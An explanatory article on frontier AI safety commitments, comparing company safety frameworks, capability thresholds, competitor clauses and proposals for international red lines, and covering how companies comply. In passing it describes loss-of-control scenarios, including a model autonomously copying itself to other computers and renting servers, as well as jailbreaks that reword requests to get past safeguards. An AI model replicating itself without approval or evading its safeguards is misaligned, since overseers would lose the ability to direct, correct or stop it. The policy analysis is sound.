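# Divided AI safety commitments and the case for binding international red lines

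## What are AI safety commitments and red lines?

AI safety commitments are promises, mostly made by AI companies, about how to handle dangerous abilities in artificial intelligence. For example, a developer may promise to test each new model for skill at designing biological weapons, and to protect the model better or hold it back if the tests find that skill. Governments have added declarations, laws and a treaty. A red line is a stricter limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. In September 2025, scientists, former heads of state and civil-society organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. The signatories want the new limits to build on the existing promises and enforce them.

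### Terms

The commitments apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that made safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This threshold rises as models improve, so OpenAI's o1-preview was frontier AI in 2024 but would not qualify now. Six months before the Seoul summit, governments had used a slightly broader definition in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It also included narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities, so a model that only designs proteins could count.

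Lawmakers often want a number instead of a comparison, and many use training compute, the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, ten times the European figure. Compute is a proxy for capability, and two models trained with the same number of operations can differ a good deal in what they can do.

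A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

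Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Some laws now use them too. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with only basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. Frameworks often group such dangers under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

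A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers can restrict who has access to the model, protect its weights (the trained parameters that make it work) from theft, or train it to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions on culturing a pathogen. Refusals are much less effective in an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. A few frameworks, including OpenAI's of April 2025, also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

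Another worry, besides misuse by people, is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The usual example is autonomous replication, where a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval, perhaps by earning money to rent servers.

### Three scales that people confuse

AI safety commitments range from voluntary to binding. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such, and the Seoul companies called their own promises "voluntary". A binding rule creates a legal duty, with legal consequences for breaking it. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A safety framework can therefore be voluntary or binding, depending on which law covers the company.

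Commitments also range from national to international. China requires providers of generative AI to show that their models will not produce prohibited content, but this rule applies only where Chinese law does. International commitments are not always binding. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which created no legal duties. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does create duties for the states that join it. Agreements between states also raise the problem of verification, or how one party checks that another complies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, an international body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

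The third scale, from adjustable threshold to fixed red line, causes the most trouble. OpenAI may still release a model that reaches its "High" level once safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it can also redraw the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic's policy had a provisional cyber category until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour, with consequences for how others treat them) is at the fixed end of the scale. Legislators could repeal the ban, but while it is in force, no safeguard can exempt a system from it.

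Campaigners for red lines sometimes blur this distinction. The *Global Call* cites the Seoul promises as a sign that companies already accept red lines, but those promises set a threshold, because they concern risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". As a last resort, the companies promise not to develop a model at all if nothing can make it safe enough. Only this promise resembles a red line, and each company decides for itself when it applies.

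Because the scales are independent, real instruments turn up in quite different combinations:

| Instrument | Legal force | Reach | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Companies from several countries | Thresholds that each company sets |
| California Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Binding | One US state | Thresholds that each developer sets |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Not binding | 193 member states | Red lines, against social scoring and mass surveillance |
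| EU AI Act, list of banned uses (2024) | Binding | 27 member states | Red lines, against social scoring among others |

None of the four combines legal force, worldwide reach and a fixed prohibition. The strongest proposals for red lines would combine all three.

### Use, behaviour and capability red lines

Some red lines limit how people use AI, and others limit what the AI system itself does. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of each. A use red line could prohibit police from using AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A behaviour red line could require a system to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, no matter who asks, including requests reworded to get past its training (a "jailbreak").

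A capability red line limits what an AI system is able to do, so a developer can break it in the laboratory before anyone uses the system. The *Global Call* lists a possible ban on developing AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Its organisers class this as a behaviour red line, defining behaviours loosely as what AI systems "can do". The distinction matters because a model that could copy itself to other computers but never does would break a capability rule while obeying a behaviour rule.

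Cyberattacks show how much the three differ in practice. A use red line would forbid people to use AI to attack, say, a hospital network. It applies to the attacker and mostly takes effect after the attack, once investigators have found out who did it. The hospital's own security staff could still use the same model to look for weaknesses in the network.

A behaviour red line moves the duty to the developer, who would have to show before release that the system will not carry out such an attack, either on instruction or of its own accord. This is hard to show because people who want a jailbreak search for the one prompt that works, so a low average failure rate in testing proves little, as the OECD essay says of behaviour rules in general. If the model is open-weight, the demonstration holds only until somebody modifies the model.

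A capability red line would forbid anyone to build or release a system above a certain level of skill. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, as worded in April 2025, suggests where such a line might lie. It covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level rather than prohibiting such a model, as a red line would. Regulators would need a way to measure skill. Anterola and colleagues point to a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as the best public proxy, but warn that it does not directly estimate success in real crime. A ban on building the system would prevent both theft and jailbreaking, since there would be no model to steal or trick. This makes it the most thorough of the three rules, but it also sacrifices the most, because it would deny defenders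 a tool for finding the same flaws first.

### What "fragmented" can mean

Critics often call the present collection of rules fragmented, and the word covers at least five different complaints.

AI companies' safety rules cover different risks. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. When two companies cover the same risk, they may still set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect from a model, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. In Anterola and colleagues' reading, a model can therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Some thresholds are too vague to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds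 for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often don't specify whether they have a novice or an expert attacker in mind.

The frameworks also differ in what happens when a threshold is crossed. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. International declarations differ in who signed them. China joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but it is not among the ten countries listed with the European Union in the following year's leaders' statement, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

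Commitments also differ in whether anyone can enforce them. A California regulator can act under a statute, but nobody can sue over a broken Seoul commitment. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, says that company frameworks "have weak teeth" and that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by a large international group of experts, similarly finds that frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability".

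People do not always mean the same thing by "fragmentation". Anterola and colleagues describe a "fragmented threshold landscape" among companies, while António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has mostly had countries in mind. "Without a common baseline, fragmentation wins", he said in New Delhi in February 2026, as quoted in the National Herald's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks*. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report in allAfrica, covers his remarks at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that November. It paraphrases him as saying that protections against AI risks remain fragmented, then quotes him as saying "we need a common foundation for AI safety".

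Not everyone who worries about fragmentation wants uniform rules. In a United Nations transcript from Geneva, a session facilitator compares AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ from country to country but work together through adapters. The facilitator argues that harmonisation is "neither realistic nor entirely necessary". The choice of remedy depends on the problem. Companies could agree on common thresholds without a treaty, but they cannot make their own promises legally binding or bring in a state that has declined to sign.

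### Outline chronology

- July 2023: seven US companies give the White House voluntary promises on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content.
- 1–2 November 2023: governments, those of China and the United States among them, issue the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- 21–22 May 2024: sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and 27 nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds, as reported in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.
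- 5 September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- February 2025: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit, the companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks.
- 22 September 2025: the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appears.
- February 2026: New Delhi hosts the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the global South.
- 6–7 July 2026: the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
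- September 2026: US technology executives sign an agreement with President Trump that rests mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.
- 23 November 2026: the UN and Barbados hold a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres calls for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

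## How do companies' safety frameworks differ?

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. According to AGORA's record, the commitments are meant to ensure that companies manage severe risks, are accountable for how they do so, and let outsiders see their approach. The agreement lets each company choose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, so two frameworks can differ considerably without either company breaking its commitments.

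Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists thirteen of the sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The other three were Inflection AI, Meta and xAI, all from the United States. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR.

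By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are not on METR's list of twelve, which also includes Magic and NVIDIA. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen frameworks because it includes one from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that was not an original signatory. Chinese developers, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are mostly absent from both counts.

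### Anthropic's policy

Companies revise their frameworks so often that any comparison needs dates. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has five entries between February and July 2026. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for all frontier developers. It explains the split as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one company paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore declines to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and in the February 2026 rewrite it dropped its earlier promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

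A company's plans for itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for developers in general. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer make a strong argument that nobody could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, not even a team backed by a leading state. It thinks this would take security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. For itself, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into security and complete logs of its critical development work, and it says that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

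In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the February version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He points out that if the policy's recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, then by Anthropic's own account anything less is not enough. That is a fair reading of the text. Anthropic would answer that one company cannot make the whole industry safe, and that a stricter Anthropic might only fall behind. The new layout at least lets readers see how far Anthropic's plan falls short of the recommendations.

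Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. "Doubling" means two years of progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. At double speed it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year, rather than the 18-fold a casual reader might expect.

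Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not by itself meet the threshold, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

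According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in an investor filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models have done. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both judgements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

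This distinction matters because Anthropic's strictest duties apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no model has, it is unclear whether those duties have begun. Anthropic also seems to think rules for individual models may not be enough. In its October roadmap, the company promises a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

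### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's last published framework, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and covers three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two levels. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, whether or not it plans to release the model.

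The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes version 2's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the reviewer finds that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework promises to reduce risk "sufficiently", and a company that decides for itself what is sufficient can always keep such a promise.

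In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Its list of risks overlaps with that of the Preparedness Framework, but it also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the older document's three categories. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

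That August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework after it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dates from 2023, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI has nevertheless adopted several rules that are stricter than its April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based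 arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because OpenAI announced these rules in a blog post, it can presumably change them without amending the framework.

Both companies leave the final decision to insiders, as this comparison of their procedures shows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Internal review, plus a published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Safety review at the end of the research stage |
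| Before release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Another safety review, and strong safeguards for a High model |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company, with a Safety Advisory Group for review and a board committee for oversight |
| Outside review | Compulsory for some reports on highly capable models, or at the Trust's request | Input from external experts |

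Anthropic has written unusually detailed rules for its outside reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for their income or reputation. They receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and have 30 days to comment in public. The rules require a review only if the report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no stake in the company, can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers can criticise a decision but not block it. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations do this kind of work.

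### Six companies side by side

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft had all published frameworks by 2025. The table describes them as METR and Williams and colleagues found them late that year, next to Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025:

| Company | Risks covered | What the thresholds measure | Timetable for tests | Can it halt development? | Role of rivals' models |
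|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | What a model could enable people, or itself, to do | Yes | Promised only in two cases that depend on rivals | Determine when Anthropic must delay |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Capability, at two levels | Yes | Yes | Can justify weaker safeguards |
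| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Capability, and for CBRN also expected harm | Yes | Yes | Can justify weaker security |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model "uniquely" enables an attack | Yes | Yes, if a critical risk remains | Help decide whether the model meets the threshold |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Scores on benchmarks | No | No, only release | None found |
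| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Capability, at four levels | Yes | Yes | Can count as part of the baseline |

Companies' safety frameworks differ in which risks they cover. xAI treats loss of control as one of its two main risks, while Meta's framework leaves it out. Anthropic's thresholds used to cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but since the 2026 rewrite they mention only chemical and biological ones. A company may still address a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate usage policy for harms that its framework does not cover. But if a company sets no threshold for a risk, outsiders have no standard to check it against.

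xAI's thresholds are the most concrete. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anyone with access to the model and the test questions can check a benchmark score, whereas two experts might disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help. The cost is that a score measures only what is in the test. A model could pass an exam in virology without being much use in a laboratory, or fail it and still solve the one problem that had held an attacker back. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while people's understanding of the risks is still developing.

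Conditions for halting matter most for the Seoul promise, which covers both development and deployment. METR found eight frameworks with conditions for halting development and nine with conditions for halting deployment. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but none for stopping development, and Magic and NVIDIA do the reverse. Anthropic has since made its promise conditional, so at most five of the six have an unconditional one.

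### Competitor clauses

Companies increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the company's previous model, or a rival's model. Williams and colleagues think the general approach is sensible but worry about using a rival's model as the baseline. In October 2025 they found that baseline, explicitly or implicitly, in at least six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

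OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The company also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted this line in September but may still lower its security level for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. This narrower clause is easier to justify because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is less well guarded elsewhere.

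Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparison in the threshold itself or in the assessment, rather than in a separate clause of this kind. Meta's highest threshold applies only if an attack would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon looks for a "material" improvement on what is already public.

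Anthropic's clause has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A broader version in October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have lobbied for regulation in the United States.

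The 2026 policy replaces this permission with promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

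One careless rival with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from its firmest commitments, its two promises to delay. Neither would apply, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all have strong measures. Some real checks would remain. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the promises don't cover. If it went ahead mainly because rivals were no safer, the board and the Trust would have to approve the Risk Report.

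The argument for competitor clauses is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that a company would have to establish three things before relying on this argument. First, it must know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, although companies struggle to measure the danger of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Second, it must know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although companies keep some safeguards secret for security reasons. Third, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

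That last step can fail even with perfect information. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the damage the first does. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either alone. Williams and colleagues compare the clause to an airline asking a regulator for permission to relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. The analogy is a little unfair, because a passenger on a safe airline is not at risk from the other airline, whereas everyone is exposed to an attack that uses the least protected AI model. It works better for accidents, where each company's users mostly depend on that company's safeguards.

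### One model under four frameworks

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that testers examine an unreleased model before any safeguards are in place. They find that it gives someone with a biology degree and no weapons experience substantial help towards making and using a known biological weapon that could cause mass casualties.

Under OpenAI's framework, this model is classified as High. The threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, so the strength of today's rival models is irrelevant. OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development and must not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It may continue development, because helping a novice with a known threat does not meet the Critical threshold. A model would reach Critical if it enabled an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it carried out the whole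 engineering process without human intervention.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The hypothetical model meets this threshold, so Anthropic must maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), vetted access for exempt users, constant searches for jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic expects these measures to support a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt. Its promises to delay would not apply, because they depend on automated research rather than weapons.

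The answer is less certain for Google DeepMind. A model reaches the company's first CBRN threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Besides the model's skill, an assessor would have to estimate how many people might try such an attack, how many would succeed with and without the model, and how many victims each attack would have. If the expected harm is severe, as it probably would be for a weapon that could kill thousands, the company must reduce the risk, and its framework has conditions for halting both deployment and development. A model with the same laboratory skill might stay below the threshold if the weapon were weaker.

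Meta's framework includes an outcome that closely matches this one, the spread of known biological weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. But a model is a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" the attack. If no other model gives equivalent help, Meta must reduce the risk, or stop development if it cannot. If another company's open-weight model already gives the same help, the attack could happen without Meta's model, so the critical threshold is not met. Meta's is the only one of the four frameworks in which someone else's release can change the classification of an unchanged model.

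| Framework | Threshold met | What must happen | If a rival has released an equally able model with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | No deployment without sufficient safeguards | Still High, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards within limits |
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Same threshold and same planned protections |
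| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1, if expected harm is severe | Safeguards, or a halt if they fall short | Same threshold, but possibly weaker security |
| Meta | Critical, if the model uniquely enables the attack | Safeguards, or an end to development | Probably no longer critical |

As long as no rival has a comparable model, all four companies would have to add safeguards before an ordinary release, assuming Google DeepMind judged the harm severe. The frameworks diverge once a less careful company has released a similar model. Anthropic's plan changes least in this example, even though its policy makes the weakest promise to halt. The company says it will apply its biological protections regardless of what others do.

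### How complete are the frameworks?

Researchers have scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

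The researchers also considered a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, which would score 54%. These figures are revised, but the revision makes little difference. The original scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the hypothetical company scored 52%.

The imaginary company, which combines the best current practices, scores 20 points more than Anthropic, the top scorer. Much of the best practice must therefore come from other companies, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. But even the combined framework would miss nearly half of the available points, so it would still have large gaps by the standards of older industries.

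These scores have several weaknesses. They measure what a company has written, so a careful developer with a short framework can score worse than a careless one with a long framework. The weights are a matter of judgement. The criteria also favour frameworks about catastrophe. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, mainly covers malicious code, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and its low score partly reflects this different aim. Each score applies only to the version the researchers read, which for Anthropic may not be the current one. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Their complaint about vagueness is stronger, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment without knowing what it requires.

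METR's review of the same kind of documents is more favourable. It looked for nine common elements in twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a way to update the framework. Eleven promise to secure their model weights, and nine have capability thresholds. The least common element, found in seven frameworks, is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Without it, a company could underestimate a model by testing it badly. METR's table has 89 positive entries out of 108, or 82%.

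A median of 18% and a total of 82% can both be right because the two analyses measure different things. METR records whether a framework includes an element, and counts even an intention to set up oversight as accountability. The scoring exercise rates how fully a company has developed the element. Together, they suggest that companies agree on what a safety framework should include but have not fully developed many of those elements.

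### Differences of wording and of substance

Many of the differences between companies' safety frameworks are only in wording and would not change what happens to the same model with the same test results. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Anthropic has rows in a table, but all three describe abilities that call for stronger protection. METR finds that the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a taxonomy of risks and thresholds. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum suggests that companies might benefit from harmonising how they use marginal risk.

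The companies' definitions of a "novice" partly overlap. OpenAI means someone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Microsoft calls a person with that sort of education "medium-skilled" and rates meaningful help to such a person with a known CBRN weapon as a High risk. It rates the risk Critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for a "low-skilled" person. G42 means someone with only introductory experience of biology. A model that could help the graduate in the example above would probably reach all four companies' thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic don't make clear whether helping a determined school-leaver with no scientific training would count, but a model that could do so could presumably help the graduate too.

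The frameworks' different baselines for measuring risk are a more serious problem. OpenAI measures the biological help a model gives against the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Meta against a world without that particular model. These baselines might give the same answer for the first dangerous model. As more such models appear, Meta's baseline rises because it includes them, while the other two stay fixed. A tenth equally dangerous model would therefore meet OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but probably not Meta's. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that comparisons with competitors could lead to "risk creep", in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody decides on the total.

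The frameworks also differ on what a company does when its safeguards fail. Meta promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. xAI's framework had no condition for stopping development. Anthropic promises to delay only while its rivals are behind or equally careful. A common definition of a dangerous biological capability would not remove this disagreement, because the companies could agree that a model had such a capability and still respond differently.

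## Do companies keep their commitments under competition?

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their safety frameworks than what the frameworks contain, because most evidence of compliance comes from the companies themselves. Two scoring exercises give an overview, and several events in 2026 tested particular promises.

### Scores for promises and for practice

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to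 the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero there, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

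A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. The scores may be too low because the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. The scores may also be too high, because the researchers took the companies' statements at face value and excluded press reports and leaks.

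The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have done the same work without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether that work was new. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises.

The Future of Life Institute grades how responsibly companies behave, regardless of what they have promised. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

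These grades depend a good deal on judgement. The reviewers chose their own weights for the 37 indicators, and nobody could verify what the companies reported. Four of the nine companies didn't return the institute's survey. One reviewer initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk and another founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so a sceptic might expect them to mark strictly. The index's findings on specific promises are more useful than its grades.

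One of those findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best grades, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

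### Missed deadlines and military work

The clearest failures concern promises with a deadline. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral both agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had not published one, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Outsiders can check this promise without access to either company and without interpreting a threshold. Competition is a poor excuse for missing the deadline, because a framework can be short and a company chooses its own rules, so keeping the promise would have taken little effort.

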